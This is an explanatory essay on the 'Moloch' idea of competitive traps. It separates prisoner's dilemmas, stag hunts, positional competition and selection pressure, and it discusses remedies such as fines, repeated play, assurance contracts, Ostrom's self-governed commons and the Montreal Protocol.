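# Remedies for coordination failure, positional competition and selection pressure

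## What the word "Moloch" groups together

Moloch is a nickname for competition that pushes every participant to give up something they value. People who write about AI risk use it often, applying it to arms races, overfishing, status contests and biological evolution. The usage goes back to Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. It was still current in October 2025, when Batu El and James Zou called their paper on language models that compete for audiences "Moloch's Bargain", as the linguistics blog Language Log noted in *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

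Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the ancient god of child sacrifice stands for prisons, armies, smokestacks and whatever else makes civilization cruel. He wanted to know who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. He thinks nobody in particular does, and he pictures the system as a demon because doing so makes it obvious how little the system resembles a person with a plan. One of his first illustrations, adapted from a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an imaginary country with two rules. Every citizen must give himself strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates this, but they all carry on because each expects the others to enforce the rules.

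### The essay

In the general definition, people competing for X get a chance to sacrifice some other value for more X. Those who take it prosper, and those who refuse die out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone and everyone is worse off in absolute terms. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, in which several independent actors make separate choices that lead to an outcome they all dislike.

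"Meditations on Moloch" gives fourteen examples, including fish farms that pollute a shared lake, rats on a crowded island, sweatshop owners, families bidding for houses near good schools, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to lure businesses from one another. It sets the last four (education, science, government corruption and the US Congress) a little apart because an outside force, such as social stigma, keeps the competition from becoming ruinous, so the result is persistent waste instead of misery.

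He offers four reasons why life isn't much worse if traps like these are so common. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the creatures that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the supply, and he thinks humanity is living through a similar period. The second is physical limits. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves, and a sect that wants as many babies as possible still has to wait nine months for each. The third is that competition sometimes serves people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and it can't let wages fall too far, or its workers will leave. He points out that this protection is fragile, because a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick is profitable as long as they don't know about it. The fourth is coordination,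 by which he means an agreement plus some way of enforcing it. Examples include laws, guilds, school rules and circles of friends who shun cheats.

He expects technology to erode everything on that list except coordination. Robots don't need sleep, so the physical limit would disappear. Minds that can copy themselves in moments would use up any surplus. Employers who could do without workers would not need to keep them content.

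But coordination has a weakness too. A government can stop companies from polluting, yet its officials are themselves competing for votes, donations and promotion. A monarch who had won every competition for good would be free of that pressure, Alexander suggests, at the risk of the monarch turning out to be Stalin. And even a perfectly run country has neighbours. If they abandon the values it protects and grow stronger by doing so, it can follow them, spend more and more on its defences, or lose. A "garden", his word for the opposite of a trap, is therefore safe only if nothing outside competes with it. So his remedy is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and his candidate for the job is a superintelligent machine, friendly to humans, with such a lead over everybody else that it can suppress all rivals permanently. (The economist Robin Hanson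 replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Earth a Status Report*, that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust protection against whole systems rotting.)

That is one final cure for fourteen problems, and the definition gives some reason to doubt that they are all the same problem. "Those who refuse die out" describes selection, while "relative to everyone else" describes rank. The definition also says that everyone ends up worse off than they needed to be, which is characteristic of a coordination failure, where actors could all do better by acting together but don't. These three often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

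### Dilemmas and stag hunts

The terms for describing coordination failures come from game theory, which deals with situations where each player's outcome depends on the other players' choices as well as his own (Pacuit and Roy, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). The players here are the actors, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one of them.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them on something minor. Silence is cooperation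 (with the accomplice, that is) and confession is defection. The four possible payoffs have traditional letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation to defect alone, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. With the numbers that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), and with the row player's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

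| Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning one that beats the alternative whatever the others do. Both players reason this way and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these results depend only on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0).

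Alexander's lake is a dilemma with a thousand players. Each of a thousand fish farms would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm that runs without a filter lowers every farm's monthly earnings, including its own, by $1. A filter costs $300 a month. If *k* other farms have no filter, a farmer earns 700 − *k* dollars with a filter and 999 − *k* without one. Removing the filter therefore gains him $299 a month however many others filter, but costs the other farmers $999 between them. If all the farms filter, each earns $700, and if none do, each earns nothing. In the story, the farmers sign a pact to use filters, but it collapses after they see a single holdout, Mike, earning $999.

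A stag hunt looks similar and works differently. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner runs off after a hare goes home hungry. In Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* the basic hare hunter does equally well whatever the other does, but Skyrms also counts the variant in which he does a little better alone, because nobody competes with him for the hares. That variant, with R=5, T=3, P=2 and S=0, gives this table:

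| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now there is no dominant strategy. If your partner is hunting stag, you want to hunt stag too (5 against 3). If he is hunting hares, you want to hunt hares (2 against 0). There are two equilibria, a good one where both hunt stag and a poor one where both hunt hares, and which one the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability that your partner hunts stag. Hunting stag is then worth 5*p* to you on average, and hunting hares is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so stag is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Here the sizes of the payoffs do matter. If the stag were smaller, you would need to be more confident that your partner would hunt it. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* opens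 with an everyday case, group work. When a project needs everyone to pitch in and you find that somebody has already left, there is little point in staying.

The essay itself contains stag hunts. The country of electric shocks is one, because if everybody stopped at once, nobody would gain by starting again. In the lake example, by contrast, every farmer has a reason to unplug his filter as soon as the others have all installed theirs. The science example is probably also a stag hunt, since Alexander writes that no scientist gains from being the only one to adopt stricter statistical methods, but that each would do so if all the others did.

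Defining Moloch as a bad equilibrium obscures this difference. The AI Alignment Forum's *Moloch* entry defines it as a bad Nash equilibrium that no one can escape by acting alone, and the blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, sums up all fourteen examples as ways of getting stuck in "bad equilibria". Both tables have a bad equilibrium, but only the hare hunters also have a better one available.

### Competition for rank

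In positional competition, actors compete for rank, so one actor's gain is another's loss. The usual example is a concert. Someone in the third row stands up to see better, the people behind him have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, with the same view as before but less comfort.

The essay's clearest case is the "two-income trap". Families compete for a limited number of houses in good school districts. One family sends a second parent out to work and outbids the rest. The others do the same, prices rise, and each family ends up with the house it would have had anyway, but with less time at home and less financial security. A two-family version would fit the first table, so positional competition and dilemmas overlap, but in positional competition the supply of the prize is also fixed. Cooperation raises the fish farmers' total profit from nothing to $700,000 a month, whereas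 it would leave the number of good houses unchanged and save the families only the time and financial security they lose by competing.

Some people use "Moloch" mainly in this sense. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree describes it as something like a god "of unhealthy competition or negative sum games" (games in which the losses add up to more than the gains). Her example is countries that spend heavily on their armies when they would all prefer to agree not to.

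### Selection pressure

The rat example needs a different explanation. On Alexander's island, the first rats have plenty to eat and spend their days making art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them, the most the island can feed, and from then on a share of every generation dies. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, until no artists are left. A sect that limits itself to two children per couple vanishes in the same way. The story draws on an argument Thomas Malthus made in 1798. As the history blog ACOUP sets it out in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, if population grows exponentially and resources only linearly, population must fairly soon reach the limit those resources set. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may not hold anywhere, and Alexander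 concedes that real evolution is less Malthusian than his island.

Selection pressure is the tendency of types that survive or spread better to replace the others, whether or not anyone chooses it. The rats in this story don't have to want to win or predict what the other rats will do. The advantage can be tiny. If the foragers start out as 1% of the island's rats and leave 1% more surviving young per generation than the artists do, they will make up half the population after about 460 generations and 99% after about 460 more.

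A hypothetical street with high rents provides a human example. Restaurants that hurry their customers cover the rent, and most of those that let people linger over coffee don't. Ten years later, nearly every restaurant on the street hurries its customers, though no owner has changed his mind about how to treat them. The fitness criterion is whatever decides which types survive and spread, which here is the ability to cover the rent.

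Selection can be written in the same notation as the games, which is probably one reason people conflate them. In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, members of a population play one another repeatedly, and those with higher payoffs reproduce faster. The 5 in the first table is then a growth rate rather than a reason for anyone to defect. Users of the site LessWrong, where much of the discussion of Moloch takes place, have a separate name for selection. According to LessWrong's *Eldritch Analogies*, Moloch stands for coordination problems and competition, while evolution is Azathoth, a "blind idiot god" from an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

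### One cure or several

Many real cases are mixtures. A sweatshop owner, for example, may face both a dilemma and selection pressure. He would like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. He shares this dilemma with the other owners, many of whom may feel as he does. If the dilemma were the only problem, an owner who paid well on principle would earn less, but with some savings he could keep doing so for years. In a market where losses close firms, he goes out of business and a less scrupulous owner takes his customers. Persuading owners to be better people therefore helps with the dilemma but does much less about the selection pressure.

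Arms races are even harder to classify, because counting missiles doesn't show which kind of problem is driving the race. If every government would disarm once it was sure the others had, the race is a stag hunt. If each would rather be the only one armed, it is a prisoner's dilemma. If each wants to be the strongest, it is positional competition. If armed states conquer unarmed ones, there is also selection among states.

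Sorting the examples is useful only if different kinds of problem need different remedies, and the essay hints that they do. Alexander doesn't think the fish farmers need a Gardener, because a government can easily solve their problem with a rule and a punishment. The people in the country of electric shocks might need even less, perhaps only a way for everyone to learn at the same moment that everyone else is about to stop. He argues for a ruler over the whole universe because neighbours outside the wall give up what the garden protects and then replace the garden. That is an argument about selection, but he applies its conclusion to everything on his list.

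The right remedy may depend on which mechanism is at work. For selection, a strong claim to test is that only a change in the fitness criterion or a single dominant actor, which Bostrom calls a singleton, can relieve the pressure. The proposed remedies for dilemmas and stag hunts are more modest, and people have tried them many times.

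## Coordination failure: penalties for dilemmas, assurance for stag hunts

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even when his partner is certain to cooperate, so more trust won't help. A penalty or some other measure has to remove the gain from defecting. In a stag hunt, a player goes after hares only because he isn't sure enough that his partner will hunt the stag, so he needs better grounds for expecting his partner to do so.

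### Taking the gain out of defection

In the dilemma table (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), a player whose partner cooperates gains T − R = 2 by defecting. Suppose an authority starts to fine defectors. It catches each defection with probability *q* and charges a fine *F*, so a defector expects to lose *qF* on average. Cooperation between two cooperators is safe if

*qF* > *T* − *R*.

If the authority catches half of all defectors, the fine has to be above 4. With a fine of 5, a defector expects 2.5 against a cooperator, when cooperating would give him 3, and −1.5 against another defector, when cooperating would give him 0. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, so the game is no longer a dilemma.

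The inequality covers only the temptation to exploit a cooperator. A player who expects his partner to defect also has a reason to defect, because he prefers P to S. To make cooperation the better choice for him, the expected penalty must exceed P − S. That gap is only 1 here, so any penalty that satisfies the inequality is large enough. In a dilemma where P − S is larger than T − R, an expected penalty between the two would turn the game into a stag hunt, and the players would still need convincing that the others will cooperate.

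Alexander's fish farm example shows how hard the condition can be to meet. A farmer who removes his filter gains $299 a month. If an inspector has a one in ten chance of catching him each month, the fine must exceed $2,990 to deter him. But no farm on the lake earns more than $999 a month, so a farmer might be unable to pay. Larger fines can make up for rare inspections only up to the amount the offender can pay.

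Inspectors also fine cooperators by mistake, with probability *r*. A cooperator then expects to lose *rF*. Only the difference between the two expected losses deters defection, so the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* > *T* − *R*. If the inspectors catch half of the defectors but also fine a tenth of the cooperators, the fine has to be above 5 instead of 4. If they can't tell the two apart, *q* equals *r* and no fine is large enough. A penalty therefore needs verification, a way of checking who kept the agreement.

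### Playing again

Players who meet repeatedly can punish each other without an outside authority. In the textbook strategy, the grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player defects and then never cooperates again.

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if he is impatient, and also if there is a good chance that the next round will never take place. Two players who keep cooperating each get *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

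*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the numbers in the table, this is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 and defection is worth 9. At 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25.

Verification matters here too, because nobody can retaliate against a defection they haven't noticed. If noticing takes *n* rounds, the defector collects *T* in each round, and the condition becomes *wⁿ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If it takes three rounds instead of one, the minimum weight on the future, *w*, rises from 0.5 to about 0.79.

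A known last round removes this incentive to cooperate. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Real people often cooperate for a while anyway, but cooperation tends to break down as the end approaches.

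A prize that ends the game has a similar effect. At a weight of 0.8, cooperating forever is worth 15. If one well-timed defection wins a prize worth 20 and leaves the loser unable to retaliate, the threat of retaliation won't deter even players who are patient by ordinary standards. A war of conquest is one example, and some people think the race to build advanced AI is another.

Even where the condition holds, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to try cooperation. Suppose the weight is 0.8 and each player chooses between the grim trigger and permanent defection. Two grim players get 15 each and two permanent defectors get 5 each. When the types meet, the grim player gets 4 and the defector 9. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Skyrms argues in *The Stag Hunt* that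 the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperating in a dilemma into the problem of cooperating in a stag hunt. This one is fairly easy, because by the formula derived further on, a player does better with the grim trigger if he thinks the chance that his partner is also playing it is above one in seven.

### Fines in the laboratory

If punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off but benefits the whole group, each member would rather the others did it, which creates another dilemma. Purely selfish players would never punish anyone, so their threats would deter nobody.

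The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total, but the contributor lost 0.6. A free rider therefore gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20. In some rounds, students could pay to punish others after seeing what they had contributed. Each token spent on punishment cost the target three, so the others had to spend more than four tokens between them to make free riding a net loss. The experimenters reshuffled the groups so that no two students met twice and a punisher could not benefit from the target's better behaviour later.

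More than four fifths of the students still punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. Fear of being fined evidently changed behaviour, and enough students were willing to pay to fine others.

Fines that individuals hand out as they please can also be wasteful. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without sanctions, sanctions without agreements, and the two together. Elinor Ostrom later described the experiment in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Eight people each divided a set of tokens between a private market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return depended on what everybody put into it. The group earned most when it put a total of 36 tokens into the shared market.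 Selfish players would put in 8 each, or 64 in total, and earn only about two fifths of the extra profit that the shared market could have yielded. Players who could neither talk nor punish put in more than 64 and earned even less.

When the experimenters let players pay a fee to fine one another but didn't let them talk, players imposed many fines, though the theory of selfish players predicts none. Overuse of the shared market fell, but the players spent so much on fees and fines that their net earnings fell substantially. Some of the fines looked like revenge by players who had been fined.

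Talking worked better than theory predicts. After ten silent rounds, the players met face to face to discuss what to do, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Nobody could enforce their agreements, and the players learned only the group's total afterwards, not who had broken the agreement. Many kept their promises anyway, and when the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprits at the next meeting. Talking helped less when one person could do more damage. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) summarises such experiments, in which groups that could talk before every round got nearly 100% of the possible net gain when each player had few tokens, but only about 60% when each had many.

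The best results came from groups that talked and then chose to adopt a system of fines they had designed themselves. They reached 90% of the optimum after subtracting the fines. Some of that may be because groups already inclined to cooperate were likelier to adopt such a system. But groups that could fine without talking had the same power to punish and wasted much of it, probably because they had never agreed on what counted as an offence.

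Rules imposed by an outside authority can work less well than letting people talk. Ostrom describes an experiment that Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran with people from ten Colombian villages, who decided how much time to spend extracting from an imaginary forest. In five villages, they could talk between rounds. In the other five, the experimenters announced a limit and gave each player a 1/16 chance of being inspected each round, roughly a realistic rate for rural inspections. The villagers under the official rule took more from the forest than those who had only talked. The low chance of inspection may help explain this, since the penalty formula requires a fine of more than sixteen times the gain from breaking the rule. The rule may also have weakened the villagers' willingness to restrain themselves, as other studies Ostrom cites suggest outside rules can.

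### How sure a stag hunter has to be

In a stag hunt, R is larger than T, so T − R is negative and there is no gain for a fine to cancel. What matters is the probability *p* that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and defecting is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Cooperation is the better choice when

*p* > (*P* − *S*)/((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

P − S is what you lose by cooperating alone, and R − T is what you lose by missing a joint success. With the payoffs in the stag hunt table (R=5, T=3, P=2, S=0), both are 2, so the threshold is again one half. If a lone stag hunter risked an injury that brought S down to −4, the threshold would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. Anything that reduces a lone cooperator's loss therefore makes cooperation easier, even if the reward for joint success stays the same.

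Group size also matters, because when a single absentee can spoil the hunt, each hunter has to be confident about all the others. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a game like this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picked a level of effort from 1 to 7. He received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents times his own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned only 10 cents.

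For a choice between 7 and 1, the confidence formula gives a threshold of one half, the same as in the stag hunt table. To pick 7 in a pair, you need to think there is at least a 50% chance that your partner will too. In a group of sixteen, you need to think there is at least a 50% chance that all fifteen others will, which takes about 95% confidence in each person if their choices are independent.

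The results fit this arithmetic. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there, although hardly anybody had started at 1. When the same two people played together every round, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. This may be partly because a regular partner who sees you pick 7 can respond in the next round. The experimenters also ran some rounds in which effort cost nothing, so picking a high number carried no risk. Nearly everyone in the large groups then moved up to 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, the groups fell to 1 again. The players had understood all along which outcome was best, but the risk that someone else would pick a lower number kept them from it.

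### Promises, and pledges that wait for others

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even in a stag hunt, players might not raise each other's confidence by saying what they are going to do. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they don't bind the sender or directly affect anyone's payoff. In Aumann's example, which *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) reproduces, players get 9 each for mutual cooperation and 7 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The confidence threshold is 7/8. A player who intends to cooperate will promise to do so because he wants his partner to cooperate. A player who intends to defect will make the same promise, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if his partner cooperates. Aumann concluded that the promise therefore carries no information.

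The argument applies whenever T is larger than P, as in the stag hunt table. It doesn't apply when the two are equal, because then a defector doesn't care what his partner does and has no motive to lie. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a game where they are equal, with 1,000 points each for mutual cooperation, 800 for defecting whatever the other did, and nothing for a lone cooperator. In the second half of the session, pairs who couldn't communicate never reached mutual cooperation. Pairs reached it 53% of the time when one player could send a message and 90% of the time when both could.

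Charness tested Aumann's harder case with students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one player in each pair ticked a box on a form to say what he intended to do, the other read the form, and then both chose. Partners changed every round. Charness used three sets of payoffs, which give confidence thresholds of 2/3, 6/7 and 7/8. With the message, 86% of pairs reached the good outcome, compared with 16% without it. The results hardly varied between the three sets of payoffs, which is surprising if players were weighing the risk according to the formula. Perhaps the message raised their confidence above all three thresholds.

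He then gave other students the same form in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept the promise in 7 of those 71. Both players cooperated in only 2 of the 90. So the form did not bind senders to their promises. It worked in the stag hunt because a sender who expected people to believe him did best by telling the truth.

Aumann's worry was partly borne out. When senders had to choose their action before writing their message, and everybody knew it, good outcomes fell to 38%. Some groups nearly always cooperated and others nearly always defected. In an experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, which Charness also discusses, both players could send messages in a game with Aumann's structure. They announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Non-binding promises usually help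 in stag hunts, but how much is hard to predict.

Ostrom's groups, by contrast, used talk to reach cooperation in what was formally a dilemma, probably because of how they talked. Charness's students ticked a box for a stranger they would not knowingly meet again. Ostrom's met face to face and could reproach each other, and playing many more rounds together gave their talk some of the force of a penalty.

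A more reliable device is an assurance contract, which removes the risk of cooperating alone. It is a pledge that takes effect only if enough others make it too. Crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target. If too few people sign, those who did are no worse off than if they hadn't. Somebody who offers to cooperate alone now gets P instead of S, so P − S in the formula becomes zero. The threshold also becomes zero, which means any chance that the others will sign is reason enough to sign.

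One weakness of assurance contracts is that a person who expects nobody else to sign has nothing to gain by signing, even if signing is free, so a contract can fail just because people expect it to. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises to pay everyone who signed a small sum if the contract fails. This makes signing worthwhile even for someone who expects failure. If everyone signs for this reason, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays nothing.

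In a dilemma, the same device is not enough by itself. Suppose the fish farmers' pact takes effect once 900 of the thousand have signed. Each farmer would like to be among the hundred who haven't, and each signatory would like to unplug his filter once the pact is running. A court could keep the filters on by enforcing the pact, but that is a penalty. Making the pact void unless all thousand sign is meant to stop farmers from holding out, because then nobody can enjoy clean water without paying for it. But suppose Mike refuses to sign. The others earn nothing if they give up and $699 each if they go ahead without him, so Mike can guess that they will go ahead.

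### The same inspectors in both games

Suppose inspectors can see every choice but cannot punish anyone. They watch one player choose and truthfully report the choice to the other player, who then chooses.

In the stag hunt, if the inspectors report that your partner has set out after the stag, you get 5 by joining him and 3 by hunting hares, so you join him. Your partner can predict that you will hear about his choice and match it, which gives him 5 if he goes for the stag and 2 if he goes for hares. He therefore goes for the stag, and both hunters do as well as they can without anyone making a threat.

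The same inspectors would not change the outcome for the two bank robbers. You do better by confessing whichever choice they report your accomplice has made, so you confess. Your accomplice foresees this and confesses too, and you each get 1.

Better information can even make defection more attractive. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting in the dilemma yields 1 + *p* more than cooperating. This gain rises from 1 when you are sure he will defect to 2 when you are sure he will cooperate.

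Inspectors can help the hunters even if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that your partner is hunting stag, and the inspectors are right nine times out of ten. In 100 such hunts, they would correctly report a stag hunter 27 times and mistake a hare hunter for one 7 times. If they report that your partner is hunting stag, your estimate should therefore rise to about 79%, well above the 50% you need to join him. With Aumann's payoffs, however, you would need 87.5%, so after the same report you would still hunt hare.

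In practice, publicity often restrains people who seem to be in a dilemma, usually because somebody acts on the information. Customers leave, neighbours stop lending their tools, or a rival retaliates in the next round. These reactions, which inspection makes possible, are what change the payoffs.

### Commons that their users govern

Ostrom spent much of her career collecting cases in which people got out of a dilemma without the government that Alexander's story about the lake suggests they need. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources for comparable information. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a better record than the government-run systems had in the same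 sample. In a later database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, the farmer-managed systems again did better than the government-run ones, with more rice grown, water shared more evenly and canals kept in better repair.

All the self-organised systems limited who could use the resource and how much each person could take, and all of them monitored users and punished cheats, so they did not depend on people being unusually unselfish. The farmers in Nepal appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. Forests also tended to be denser where local users did more monitoring, whereas a comparison of 163 forests found no difference in density between officially protected areas and the rest. When legal protection exists only on paper, people who break the rules are unlikely to be caught.

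Ostrom's team did not find a single case of the grim trigger, a standard punishment in textbooks. The long-lived systems tended to start with very mild penalties and increase them for repeat offenders, which makes sense when people can make mistakes. If a farmer takes water on the wrong day because he misread the schedule, a grim trigger would destroy the whole arrangement. With a small fine, he learns that someone is watching, and the others see that he hasn't got away with it. Mild penalties may therefore both deter offenders and reassure everyone else, which matters because many people will keep to a rule as long as they are confident that they aren't the only ones.

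Ostrom listed the design principles that the durable systems shared. Besides monitoring and graduated sanctions, they include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing those rules, cheap ways of settling disputes, and a government that lets users make their own rules. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies that assessed the principles, and two thirds supported them. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds because almost none of it comes from randomly assigning rules to villages. Groups whose members trust each other may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a forest. Ostrom also warned that many groups try to organise and fail.

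Most of the successes also share features that make the formulas easy to satisfy. The users live nearby, know one another, expect to be there next year and can see a neighbour's sluice gate from the path. So cheating is likely to be detected, users care a lot about future consequences, and even a modest penalty matters to them.

### The Montreal Protocol

No higher authority can fine governments, they can't always see what other governments are doing, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty to get around these difficulties. Its members committed to cutting back chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every country gains from an intact ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so a country that would find it expensive to give them up had reason to let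 others do it. It could even profit by selling CFCs to other countries or attracting the factories that made them.

The treaty dealt with this by restricting trade. Members had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying products containing CFCs from them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions changed the kind of game governments were playing. When a treaty has few members, a country loses little trade by staying out. Each new member increases that loss, and past some tipping point a country does better by joining.

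The dilemma table shows how this works with two countries. Suppose a country that stays out loses 3 if the other has joined, because the member refuses to trade with it, and loses nothing if the other has stayed out as well. The temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2, and the others don't change:

| Dilemma with a trade ban | Other joins | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Stay out** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

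The penalty has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt. Each country now wants to join if the other does and to stay out if it doesn't, so each still needs assurance that the other will join. The confidence it needs is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

The treaty would not enter into force until at least eleven countries had ratified it, and these had to account for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. No government therefore risked giving up CFCs almost alone, and when the treaty took effect, it would have enough members for its trade restrictions to work. It came into force in January 1989, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

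Barrett also explains why outsiders believed the threat. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, which gives it a reason to back down. Here, trade restrictions protected members' industries from competitors still using cheap CFCs, so members had a reason to enforce the restrictions.

It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the restrictions. The United States, the largest producer, had estimated that phasing out CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country followed, so it hardly faced a dilemma. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper for everyone. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, so the threat of losing trade had evidently not been enough for them. A treaty on goods that are costly to replace and go into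 nearly everything countries trade, such as fossil fuels, would need a much larger penalty, which members would find much more painful to impose. Laboratory games can't show how large it would have to be. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, credits such games with advancing the understanding of cooperation by simplifying the trade-off between private and common interests. But the complications left out of the games often decide the outcome of treaty negotiations.

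The protocol also depends on detection. In 2018 a team of atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Until then, the producers had sold CFC-11 for years at little risk, even though the treaty had nearly two hundred members and some of the strongest penalties in environmental law.

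## Positional competition: caps, taxes and smaller prizes

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could protect the ozone layer by cooperating, but competitors for rank can save only what they would otherwise spend on competing, which can be a lot.

The economist Fred Hirsch built his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) on this difference. Economic growth can give every household a refrigerator, but it can't give every household what Hirsch called positional goods, such as a quiet house by the lake, a senior job or a degree that impresses employers because few people have one. As people grow richer, they spend more of their income on these goods, and much of the extra spending only raises the price or lengthens the queue. If most applicants for a job have a degree, employers start asking for a second one, and people study for longer to get the same jobs. This happens even though everyone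 is honest and each student is right that another degree will improve their chances.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 a blow from a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a Newsweek report on why players still didn't wear helmets. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One admitted that he went without a helmet only because the other players did, and said nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one.

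Schelling later focused on the disadvantage of wearing a helmet in hockey. In the economist Robert Frank's retelling (Taipei Times, 2005), a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which improves his team's chances of winning. Other players then take theirs off too, the teams' chances return to what they were, and everyone runs a higher risk of injury. Frank adds that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

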